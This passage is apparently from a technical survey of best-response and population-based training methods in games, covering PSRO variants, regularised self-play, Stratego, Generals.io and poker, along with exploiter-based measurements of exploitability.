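The number of rounds can also be very large. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

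If both players start with only 0 in their stores, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. The next meta-strategy is "always 1", and the best response to that is 2. Double oracle goes through every number in this way up to n − 1. Starting from random numbers does not help much, since there is a good chance that both are in the lower half.

Now let each player choose the number one binary digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. With k digits there are 2ᵏ numbers, but the game needs only a few states per digit, because it just has to track which number is ahead and whether the gap could still end up exactly one. Each extra digit therefore makes the game slightly larger but doubles the number of rounds double oracle needs. With 20 digits, it needs about a million rounds to find a policy as simple as "always choose 1".

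Best responses and meta-game equilibria in this game are always unique, so better tie-breaking would not help, though it would in some other games. When both players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's result depends on the algorithm choosing the least helpful response whenever several are equally good. For games whose states form a tree, as in poker, it also depends on an unlucky starting point and an unlucky choice among equilibria. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. In tree-shaped games, the number of rounds extensive-form double oracle needs is guaranteed to grow at most polynomially with the size of the game.

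Changing the rule for the meta-strategy cannot remove the problem entirely. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that uses only the payoff table of stored policies, there is a game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The table contains no information about strategies that have not been stored, so the rule cannot identify which addition would help most.

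Global PSRO compares several candidate policies before adding one to the store. It trains responses to several mixtures of the stored policies. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that response joined the store, and it picks the response with the lowest estimate. In rock-paper-scissors, adding paper to a store with only rock would lower the exploitability of the best mixture from 1 to a third.

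Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards. All methods used the same number of simulated steps, including those Global PSRO used for its estimates. After about 154 million steps, the best mixture of Global PSRO's stored policies had an estimated exploitability of 0.046, averaged over the two players. PSRO with an equilibrium solver reached 0.193, and the best competing method reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the equilibrium solver was slightly better. A small set of stored policies already covers most of such a game, so the extra information helps little.

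### Sharing experience between players

PSRO can also simulate fewer games in each round. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* describes a version that simulates one set of games per round, with every player following its meta-strategy, and trains all the players' responses on those games. This halves the number of training games with two players and reduces it by a larger fraction with more players.

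A best response may take actions that none of the stored policies take, and the shared games then contain little evidence about how well those actions work. This made little difference in Kuhn poker, where the games covered every situation. In the larger Leduc poker, the simple version stopped improving while ordinary PSRO continued to improve. The best remedy was to collect the shared games with each player following its in-training response half of the time. That version came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc with half the training games. Making every tenth round an ordinary PSRO round closed the remaining gap.

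The method's theorem bounds a player's gain from deviating by ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the error of the learned responses, R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and δ is the share of exploration. With δ at one half, the bound is at least R. Since no player can gain more than R, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this setting, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

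### Language models that write the response

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning in the best-response step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the meta-strategy or a summary of how they play, and it writes a program intended to beat them. The system plays the program against the meta-strategy, may prompt the model to improve it, and adds the result to the store.

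The researchers tested this in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. After 20 iterations of the loop, the best-balanced version won about 160 more throws than it lost in an average match, and its average net loss against its toughest opponent was 38. PSRO with a neural network had a net loss of 109 throws on average and 423 in its worst match-up. It was a weak baseline, since a player who throws at random would break even.

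When the model received no information about the opponents, its programs still won by 135 throws on average, but they lost by 614 in the worst match-up. The model could evidently produce programs that beat ordinary players without this information. Responding to a specific population mainly protected its programs against strong opponents.

Hennes and colleagues also tried matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker. The strongest version used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score best. It won an average of 49.3 chips per match against three fixed opponents, compared with 39.8 for a near-equilibrium strategy. The whole advantage came from an opponent that always calls, which lost 110.3 chips per match to the AlphaEvolve version and 62.1 to the near-equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent that always folds, the AlphaEvolve version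 won 42.0 and the near-equilibrium strategy won 57.4. The AlphaEvolve version also lost 4.4 to the near-equilibrium strategy itself. The test included only these three opponents, and a program trained specifically to beat the final policy might beat it by much more.

People can read the programs, which they cannot do with a neural network. One poker program, for example, estimates how often the opponent folds and uses the estimate to decide when to bluff. The method needs fewer simulated games but many calls to a language model. The researchers do not know whether it would work in games as large as StarCraft, where a description of the situation may not fit in the model's input.

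### Searching for a better meta-strategy solver

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that picks the meta-strategy. It started with a solver that weights all policies equally, repeatedly rewrote the solver's code, and scored each version by the exploitability that PSRO reached with it on four small games.

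The best program was complicated, and when the researchers removed its parts one by one, they found that several did not help on other games. The remaining parts led them to a simpler solver, projection matching. For each stored policy, it computes the expected payoff against the opponents' current mixture and subtracts the average payoff of all the stored policies. It adds up these differences over many steps and gives each policy a probability proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. The final meta-strategy is the average of these probabilities over all the steps, and the number of steps increases with the population size.

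In all 18 games, the original program and the simplified one were both among the three best solvers, and they had the lowest exploitability in 12. The tests used exact best responses and games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations, so they do not show whether the advantage would hold despite the errors of deep reinforcement learning. The results also come from a single run of the search.

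### Games with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so it does not matter which one the solver finds. With more players, or with payoffs that are not zero-sum, equilibria can be very different, and computing even one is hard in general. A response trained against one equilibrium may do badly if the other players settle on another.

One alternative is a correlated equilibrium, in which players choose their actions based on a shared random signal and no player gains by ignoring it. In the earlier matching game, the signal can be a coin that both players see, with heads meaning A and tails meaning B. Both players then always receive 10, instead of the average of 5 from separate coin tosses. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, a version of PSRO called Joint PSRO uses correlated equilibria as its meta-strategies and provably converges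 to a correlated equilibrium.

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so Joint PSRO picks the one with the highest Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the joint outcomes. This criterion favours spreading probability widely and always selects a single equilibrium, though not necessarily one with a high payoff. In the matching game it selects the equal mixture of all four outcomes, which has an expected payoff of only 5. This mixture is useful for exposing the learner to many situations, but it would be a poor choice for actual play.

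Another solver, α-Rank, replaces the equilibrium with a model of players who repeatedly switch policies, mostly to ones that earn them more. It weights each combination of policies by how often this process visits it. In the matching game, the process soon leaves the mismatched pairs and spends nearly all its time at the matched ones. The weights are always unique and are easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. When PSRO uses α-Rank, however, the learner must look for a policy that improves on its present result against as much of the weighted population as possible, even if only slightly, rather than the policy with the highest average payoff.

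Both solvers still need the payoff table with its Kⁿ entries. Bighashdel and colleagues discuss a proposal to approximate a large game as a sum of two-player games, one for each pair of players. With six players and ten policies each, this would require 15 tables of 100 entries instead of one table with a million. The approximation is good only if each player's payoff depends mostly on its separate interactions with each of the others.

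## Do best-response methods beat plain self-play?

Recent comparisons mostly favour self-play over explicit best-response methods, as long as the self-play learner has a strong enough incentive to stay unpredictable. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle without improving, and for years researchers took this as a reason to prefer explicit best responses. But the population methods in the last section need a lot of computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating games for the payoff table takes up most of PSRO's running time, and self-play needs no such table.

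### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that magnetic mirror descent, the regularised update described earlier, resembles much older policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters directly towards higher expected return. The most widely used of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also rewards random play and limits how far one update can change the policy. If magnetic mirror descent works in games with hidden information, PPO should too. Yet papers on such games had mostly used PPO as a baseline that lost.

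To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five fairly large games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are "classical" and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a race to connect two opposite edges), played on 3-by-3 boards where neither player sees the other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another one in the classical version but loses the turn in the abrupt version. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, the distinct situations a player can be in given everything it has seen. Leduc poker, the usual test game, has 936. A learner in Leduc keeps returning to the same few hundred situations and succeeds by getting the probabilities exactly right, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it never met in training.

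The test compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent) with NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER. ESCHER is a deep-learning version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to solve poker. It tracks each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned in a given situation, and shifts play towards the actions with the most regret.

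Each algorithm ran with 50 randomly chosen settings on each game, three times per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each algorithm and game then ran again with ten new random seeds each, adding 1,750 runs, because a setting can rank among the best of 50 partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable and about equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

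PSRO was highly exploitable on the four board games. An exploitability of 1, averaged over the two seats, means that a best-responding opponent wins every game. Half of PSRO's settings scored 0.99 or higher, and only a tenth got below about 0.8. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. Those two figures were measured against a trained opponent, so the exact values may be higher, but the gap is very large. PSRO did worse with up to 160,000 training games per response than with at most 8,000, probably because fewer responses then fit into the same budget.

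PSRO did sometimes find an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, where the first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so the equilibrium needs no randomising. Rudolph and colleagues found a similar pattern without neural networks when they ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 rounds and compared it with a modern regret-based solver. Fictitious play was just as accurate in classical Dark Hex, but in the other three board games its result was about 190 to 800 times as exploitable as the solver's. Best-response methods therefore struggle partly because their mixtures converge slowly, which better networks would not fix. However, exact calculations are a poor guide to how regret-based methods perform with neural networks. Regret-based methods did extremely well in the exact calculations, but ESCHER, which uses neural networks, did badly.

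### Why PPO had looked weak

The weight on the entropy bonus had a large effect. Averaged over the games, the policy-gradient methods were least exploitable with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults for PPO in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01, which suits single-agent problems. A researcher who ran PPO with the defaults on a hidden-information game would have seen it fail and could easily have blamed self-play.

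R-NaD lagged even though it too is a form of regularised self-play. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, suspect the cause is its update rule, which has had far less development than PPO. Their method keeps R-NaD's central idea, a reference policy that moves each time learning settles, but uses ordinary policy-gradient updates. It was at least as hard to exploit as earlier methods in Leduc poker, Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe.

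### What the comparison leaves open

Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are closely related. They tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and for double oracle they used the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist and some, such as Global PSRO, can do much better. All the algorithms also still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up with more training.

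They had also predicted that the rival methods would lose and then tuned those methods themselves, so they published every run. Another confound is that PSRO and NFSP learned their best responses with DQN, while the winning methods all used policy gradients. Some of the gap may therefore come from the learning algorithm rather than the population method that used it.

### Ataraxos

Stratego is a harder test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that trains only against itself, without a population.

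Ataraxos starts training with a strong penalty for predictable play and large updates, and both shrink together as training goes on. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it stopped learning, and it often became easy to exploit.

The program also searches during a game. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many of these predictions, using its own policy for both sides. It then uses the results for one more regularised update, which applies only to the current decision.

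In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and is the most decorated Stratego player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, he lost 21–26 with three draws to the network without search, then 14–31 with five draws to the version with search, which used the same opening arrangements.

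Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's earlier program DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best humans, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. Both programs used regularised self-play and neither trained against a population, so the result shows how strong a program can become through self-play in a very large game, but not that training against a population would have done worse.

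One of their tests removed the penalty that the search normally applies for moving away from the network's own policy. The program was rated 2218 with the penalty and 1733 without it, while the network alone was rated 2095. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1733 would score only about 11 percent against one rated 2095. Without the penalty, the search plays almost exactly the best response to a copy of itself, and real opponents do not play like that copy.

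### Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether training an agent for a real-time strategy game requires a pool of opponents. In Generals.io, each player spreads an army over a grid, sees only the area around its own cells, and tries to capture the opponent's general. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both trained against past versions of themselves in larger games of this kind. The Generals.io agent trained only against its current self, using PPO with a randomness bonus, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Its training games did start with the two generals close together, though, and the distance between them increased as the agent improved.

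After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public ranking for two months. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat an earlier bot 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure. That bot learned from expert games, hand-designed rewards and a small population, but it also had a different network, so the result does not isolate the effect of the population.

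The agent that played in public was a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. In direct games it led the latest network by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the average retains skills against opponents that self-play no longer produces. If they are right, the running average gives some of the benefit of a population with almost no extra computation.

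### Street Fighter

Some of the evidence for population methods comes from the fighting game Street Fighter. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents results that first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024), which Ding wrote with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin. The agents take screen images as input, and both sides play the same character. The population methods started from a policy that had trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

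To test each method, Ding froze its best policy and trained a new PPO agent to beat it. Ding calls the new agent's win rate the policy's exploitability, so a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time would score 50 percent. Each cell gives exploitability for the policy on the left of the screen, then for the one on the right.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
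|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO produced the highest ratings, and their policies were harder to exploit than the policy trained only against the built-in opponent. But independent PPO, in which two agents learn by playing each other, was about as hard to exploit as the league. By the Elo formula, the league's left-side agent would win about 95 percent of its games against independent PPO's right-side agent, yet an exploiter beat each of these two agents more than 90 percent of the time.

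None of the policies was close to an equilibrium. People could beat them fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks. On the right side, the built-in opponent's rating of 1541 was also higher than that of every trained agent.

The comparison favours the populations in one respect, since they trained for about 4 to 14 times as many steps as independent PPO, which Ding stopped when its ratings levelled off. All the methods used the same PPO settings, so the study did not include self-play tuned for hidden information the way Rudolph and colleagues did.

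### Racing drones

Drone racing provides a better case for populations. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race through gates. The game is not zero-sum because two drones that collide both lose, so low exploitability is no longer the obvious goal.

The comparison used 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Some drones had trained alone. Others had trained in groups of four that learned together (independent PPO) or against past versions of themselves (fictitious self-play). In the league version, drones trained against past versions of themselves and a fixed set of drones from the first two methods.

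The drones trained alone were fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places. They also crashed most often and failed to finish most of their races. League-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds per lap and completed more of the race than any others. Drones trained with fictitious self-play were slower, at 5.06 seconds, and completed about 80 percent of the race.

Drones trained together with independent PPO almost never hit each other, because each had settled on its own line through the course. When a drone raced against three copies of itself, all four tried to fly the same line, and average race completion fell to about 60 percent. Drones trained with fictitious self-play or league training completed about 90 percent in the same test. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, the league-trained drones still completed 56 percent and did better than those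 trained with fictitious self-play.

The best method depends on the scoring. Geles and colleagues note that the reckless drones may be the better choice if only first place counts.

### Exploding Kittens

An agent's training opponents can also improve its results against one group of players and worsen them against another. Exploding Kittens is a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck, in which a player who draws the wrong card usually loses. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents for the two-player version with several recipes and tested them over 1.33 million games. One recipe differed in how often the agent played fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself.

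Agents trained with this recipe did best against all four outside opponents, which were a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But against the other trained agents, their average rank was 17.7 out of 20. Practice against weak or unusual players had taught them to exploit mistakes that the stronger agents rarely made.

The ranking also depended on how wins were counted. In a tournament of 50 agents, one agent came first by total games won but eighth by the number of opponents it beat. For example, an agent that wins 90 percent of its games against four weak opponents and 45 percent against six strong ones wins 63 percent overall but beats only four opponents. An agent that wins 52 percent against each of the ten has a lower total but beats them all.

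Among the top 20 agents, 15 percent of the possible trios form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If a coin toss decided each pairing, the expected figure would be 25 percent. Some of the cycles may be due to chance in close match-ups, but a single rating cannot represent the real ones because it ranks all agents in a single order.

### Why win rates and exploitability disagree

A win rate is an average over the opponents an agent faces, so it changes when they do. Exploitability depends only on the possible opponent that does best against the agent, which may not be among those it faced. The league agent in Street Fighter had a high rating because no opponent in its tournament had trained specifically to beat it.

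In a two-player zero-sum game, head-to-head results can only give a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. If an opponent wins an average of 0.2 per game from the policy, over both seats and beyond the value of the game, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.2. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by a wide margin, but this does not limit how much a better-prepared opponent could win from it. The match was also only twenty games, whereas an exploiter trains for millions of steps, and Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents trained specifically against them.

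Low exploitability does not guarantee a high win rate either. In Leduc poker, as the last section described, NFSP was less exploitable than PSRO but won less against fixed opponents.

### When the extra cost pays

For a two-player zero-sum game with a fast simulator, the evidence favours starting with regularised self-play and tuning it well. No comparison here shows a population method reaching lower exploitability than well-tuned self-play with the same compute. Testing the newer PSRO variants on the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, with the same inner learner for every method, could change this conclusion.

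Training against extra opponents is more clearly worthwhile when the agent will meet players unlike itself in a game that is not zero-sum, as in the drone races. The benefit there came from adding a varied set of opponents, which does not require a payoff table or an equilibrium solver.

The best evidence for training explicit exploiters still comes from AlphaStar, whose main agent became much stronger when its league included exploiters. Training the exploiters took extra compute, however, which may explain some of the gain.

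A best response can also test a policy after training. Training one exploiter against the finished policy takes a single reinforcement learning run, which is far less computation than PSRO needs. In Street Fighter, this test showed that the highest-rated agent was nearly as easy to beat as the others. The exploiter only approximates a best response, so the policy may still have a weakness even if the exploiter fails to win.

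## When can a best response be computed at all?

The definition of a best response assumes that the player can compute it. The player may be unable to do so because the game is too large, because it lacks information it needs, or because the opponent has a memory that makes its behaviour hard to plan against. A large game only requires more computing power, but against some opponents with memory, no computer program can play a best response.

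### One pass over the game tree

A finite game can be drawn as a tree whose branches are the players' moves and the chance events. If the opponent's policy is known, a single pass from the ends of the tree back to the start finds an exact best response. At each end point, the algorithm multiplies the responding player's payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead there. Working backward, it adds up the values of the branches wherever the opponent or chance acts, and picks the branch with the highest value wherever the responding player acts.

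Hidden information complicates the last step, because the player has to make the same choice in all the states it cannot tell apart. In the one-bet poker game from earlier, with 2 chips in the pot, suppose player A always bets with the best card and bets 80 percent of the time with the worst. When B sees a bet, the best card has weight 0.5 and the worst card has weight 0.4. Calling loses 2 chips to the best card and wins 4 from the worst, so its value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.6. Folding is worth 0, so B should call every bet. B would earn more by calling only the bluffs but cannot tell which bets those are.

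Hidden information adds little work to computing a best response as long as the computer can visit the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues report that an exact best response in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds to compute.

### Limit hold'em

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. A pass over all of them would take ten years even at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found the same exact answer in 76 processor-days by reorganising the work:

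- Their algorithm walks through a much smaller tree that contains only what both players can see, which is the bets and the shared cards. At each point it handles all of a player's possible hands together, so it looks up the opponent's probabilities once instead of once per hand. They estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster.
- Only the ranking of the two hands decides who wins at the end. Sorting the hands by strength avoids comparing every pair, which is 7.7 times faster.
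- Many deals differ only in their suits. If the tested program treats such deals alike, one of each kind is enough, and the tree shrinks by a factor of 21.5.
- The rest of the work splits into 24,570 independent parts, so 72 processors can finish it in just over a day.

Johanson and colleagues used the method on programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per game, and exploitability is averaged over the two seats. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

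| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was the top-ranked program. Hyperborean and PULPO did almost equally well against it, but PULPO was about three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO also won the competition's other event, which was scored by total winnings against all the entrants.

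Most of these programs came from solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues found that solving the simplified game for long enough slowly made the policy more exploitable in real poker, even though it was still improving in the simplified game. Without an exact best response in real poker, researchers would have mistaken this for progress.

The method does not extend to no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes and the tree has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

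### Games too long to write out

A game with short rules can have an enormous tree, because the tree grows exponentially with the number of moves. When the tree is too large to search, a player who can't see the full state has to compute a best response from the rules. Against a fixed opponent, this is a partially observable planning problem, as the first section explained. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such problems are PSPACE-hard even when the number of steps is limited. Roughly, this means every known method needs exponential time on some of them. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later proved that with unlimited steps, no algorithm can solve all of them exactly.

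These are worst-case results. They show that some problems of this type defeat any given method, but many individual problems are easy.

### Opponents with a memory

An opponent's memory can make a best response hard to compute even when both players see everything. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) studies opponents whose actions depend on the current state and the last K steps of play. Against such an opponent, there is always a best response that also remembers only K steps and never randomises, because the learner can treat the recent steps as part of the state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner has five situations to plan for, including the first round, if the opponent remembers one round, and about 1.4 million if it remembers ten.

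Some opponents have a more compact description as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as the game goes on. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Gilboa (1988) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that finding a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is computationally hard otherwise. The learner has to track all the machines at once, and ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

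Limiting the learner's memory can make a best response harder to compute. With no size limit, the best machine against a known automaton is easy to find, because it can copy the opponent's states. Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, showed that finding the best machine below a given size is NP-complete, so no known fast method always works.

The learner may also not know which machine it is facing. Suppose the opponent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to always cooperate. Cooperating throughout earns −1 per round against both. The learner could instead test the opponent by defecting in round 1, cooperating in round 2, and watching the response. Against tit-for-tat, the learner gains 1 point in the first round and loses 4 in the second, so it ends up 3 points worse off than if it had cooperated throughout. If the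 opponent always cooperates, the learner can defect from round 3 onwards and end up 9 points better off. The test therefore gains 3 points on average. But if the opponent might also be one that defects forever after a single defection, the test could lose far more than it gained.

The learner therefore has to weigh what each move would reveal against the harm it might do with each possible opponent. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games with mixed strategies*, proved that this problem cannot be solved in polynomial time in the worst case, but that it can if the number of possible automata is known in advance.

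Zhu and Lin proved that, in games with several states, finding a best response to a mixture of constant-memory policies is exactly as hard as solving contextual Markov decision processes, in which a hidden variable, chosen once at the start, determines the rewards and transitions. Researchers suspect, but have not proved, that these are about as hard as partially observable problems in general. If they are right, the exact best response could be uncomputable even against an opponent who picks at random from a few simple policies.

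PSRO's learners face a problem of this form because each opponent is drawn from a mixture of stored policies. The games in its experiments end after a limited number of moves, however, so the uncomputability does not arise there. The difficulty also depends on the opponent keeping the same policy for the whole match. If it drew a new policy every round, independently of earlier play, the mixture would act like a single constant-memory policy and the problem would become easy again.

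### Opponents with no computable best response

In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved that some computer programs have no best response that any program can play. This holds in a large class of repeated games with discounted payoffs, including the prisoner's dilemma, for which Vicki Knoblauch had published a result of this kind in 1994. By contrast, every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton. There may be no automaton that can find it, but a general computer program can.

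A simplified example, with payoffs averaged over infinitely many rounds, illustrates the problem. All computer programs can be put in a numbered list. Some eventually stop and print 0, some stop and print 1, and the rest do something else or run forever. No algorithm can give an answer for every program on the list and be right about all those that print 0 or 1.

Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates and requires cooperation in return, except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when the learner's move counts as a guess about the next program on the list. Cooperation means 0 and defection means 1. As the game continues, the opponent runs each listed program a little further. It defects forever if a program stops and shows that a guess was wrong, or if the learner defects in an ordinary round. A correct sequence of guesses exists, and a learner who followed it and cooperated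 in all other rounds would average −1 per round. But any learner that is a computer program must eventually guess wrong, and once the opponent detects the error, the learner can average no more than −3.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) identifies exactly which of these games allow a computable opponent with no computable best response when payoffs are averaged over rounds. In some games, every computable opponent has a computable best response.

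These theorems prove that such opponents exist, but not that a player is likely to meet one. Discounting also weakens the result. A learner that knows the opponent's program can get as close to the best response as it likes by planning a large enough finite number of rounds, because later rounds hardly count. If each round counts 99 percent as much as the one before, the first 460 rounds carry about 99 percent of the total weight. But there are 2⁴⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves over those rounds, so this guarantee has no practical use unless some structure shortens the search.

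### Attacking a policy without solving the game

When an exact best response cannot be computed, researchers build an attacker, play it against the policy under test, and record how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. If the attacker wins nothing, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because every policy's exploitability is at least zero.

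*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an attacker that looks only one action ahead. It uses the tested program's action probabilities to work out how likely each hidden hand is. For each bet, it then calculates how often the program would fold and how often the attacker would win if the program didn't fold, assuming no further betting.

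Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of winning. Checking is worth 60. If the program would fold 40 percent of the time to a bet of 100, and the attacker would win half of the remaining hands, the bet is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100) = 70

and the attacker bets.

Even this simple attacker won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) from each of four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. A program that folded every hand would have lost 750 mbb/hand. In direct matches, the three best programs of 2016 were less than 24 mbb/hand apart.

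The size of the bound depends heavily on how the attacker plays. Against a player who always calls, a true best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 0 when it could only fold or call. It won 34 when it could also make a pot-sized bet or go all-in, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round to bet, since more cards were visible by then.

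They also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but had trained with only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it used the same few sizes, although a full best response with those sizes would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the attacker won 2,403. The first test alone would not have revealed a weakness that large.

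### Learning the attack

Local best response relies on a rule specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network and used a tree search like AlphaZero's to look further ahead. Before each simulation, the search samples the opponent's hidden cards using the probabilities implied by the opponent's known policy. The network learns from the search results.

They compared the two attackers on a version of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes, against simple players whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99 percent of the exploitability and local best response found 65 percent. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 69 percent and local best response found 99 percent, because local best response assumes that nobody bets again after its move, and a player who always calls never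 bets.

In chess, the learned attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues had trained for 50,000 steps, but not copies trained for 100,000 steps or more. The longer-trained program was not especially strong, since it could not beat the engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a first game and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the failure reflects the attacker's training more than the program's chess. Against their Go program, the same method found a way to win that involved how the game is scored at the end.

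The attack also takes a lot of computation. In the large games, it ran for a day on 68 of Google's AI chips. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation.

The simplest option, which Ding used for Street Fighter, is to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent against the frozen policy, without any search. This attacker does not need access to the policy's probabilities. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit poker programs, includes an attacker of this kind alongside local best response.

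Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used the same approach to test Solly, a program for Liar's Poker. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns either bidding on how often a digit appears across all the hands or challenging a bid. Solly learned by regularised self-play in a reduced version where each player has three digits between 1 and 3. For the three-player game, they trained a separate DQN attacker for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two.

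The attackers won about 1 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2, against a version of Solly from early in training, and about 0.25 against later versions. If Solly played all three seats, its average result across them would be 0, so the attackers had still found a real weakness in the later versions. In the two-player game, an attacker won 56 percent of 1,000 hands and experienced human players won 52 percent of 100 hands, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

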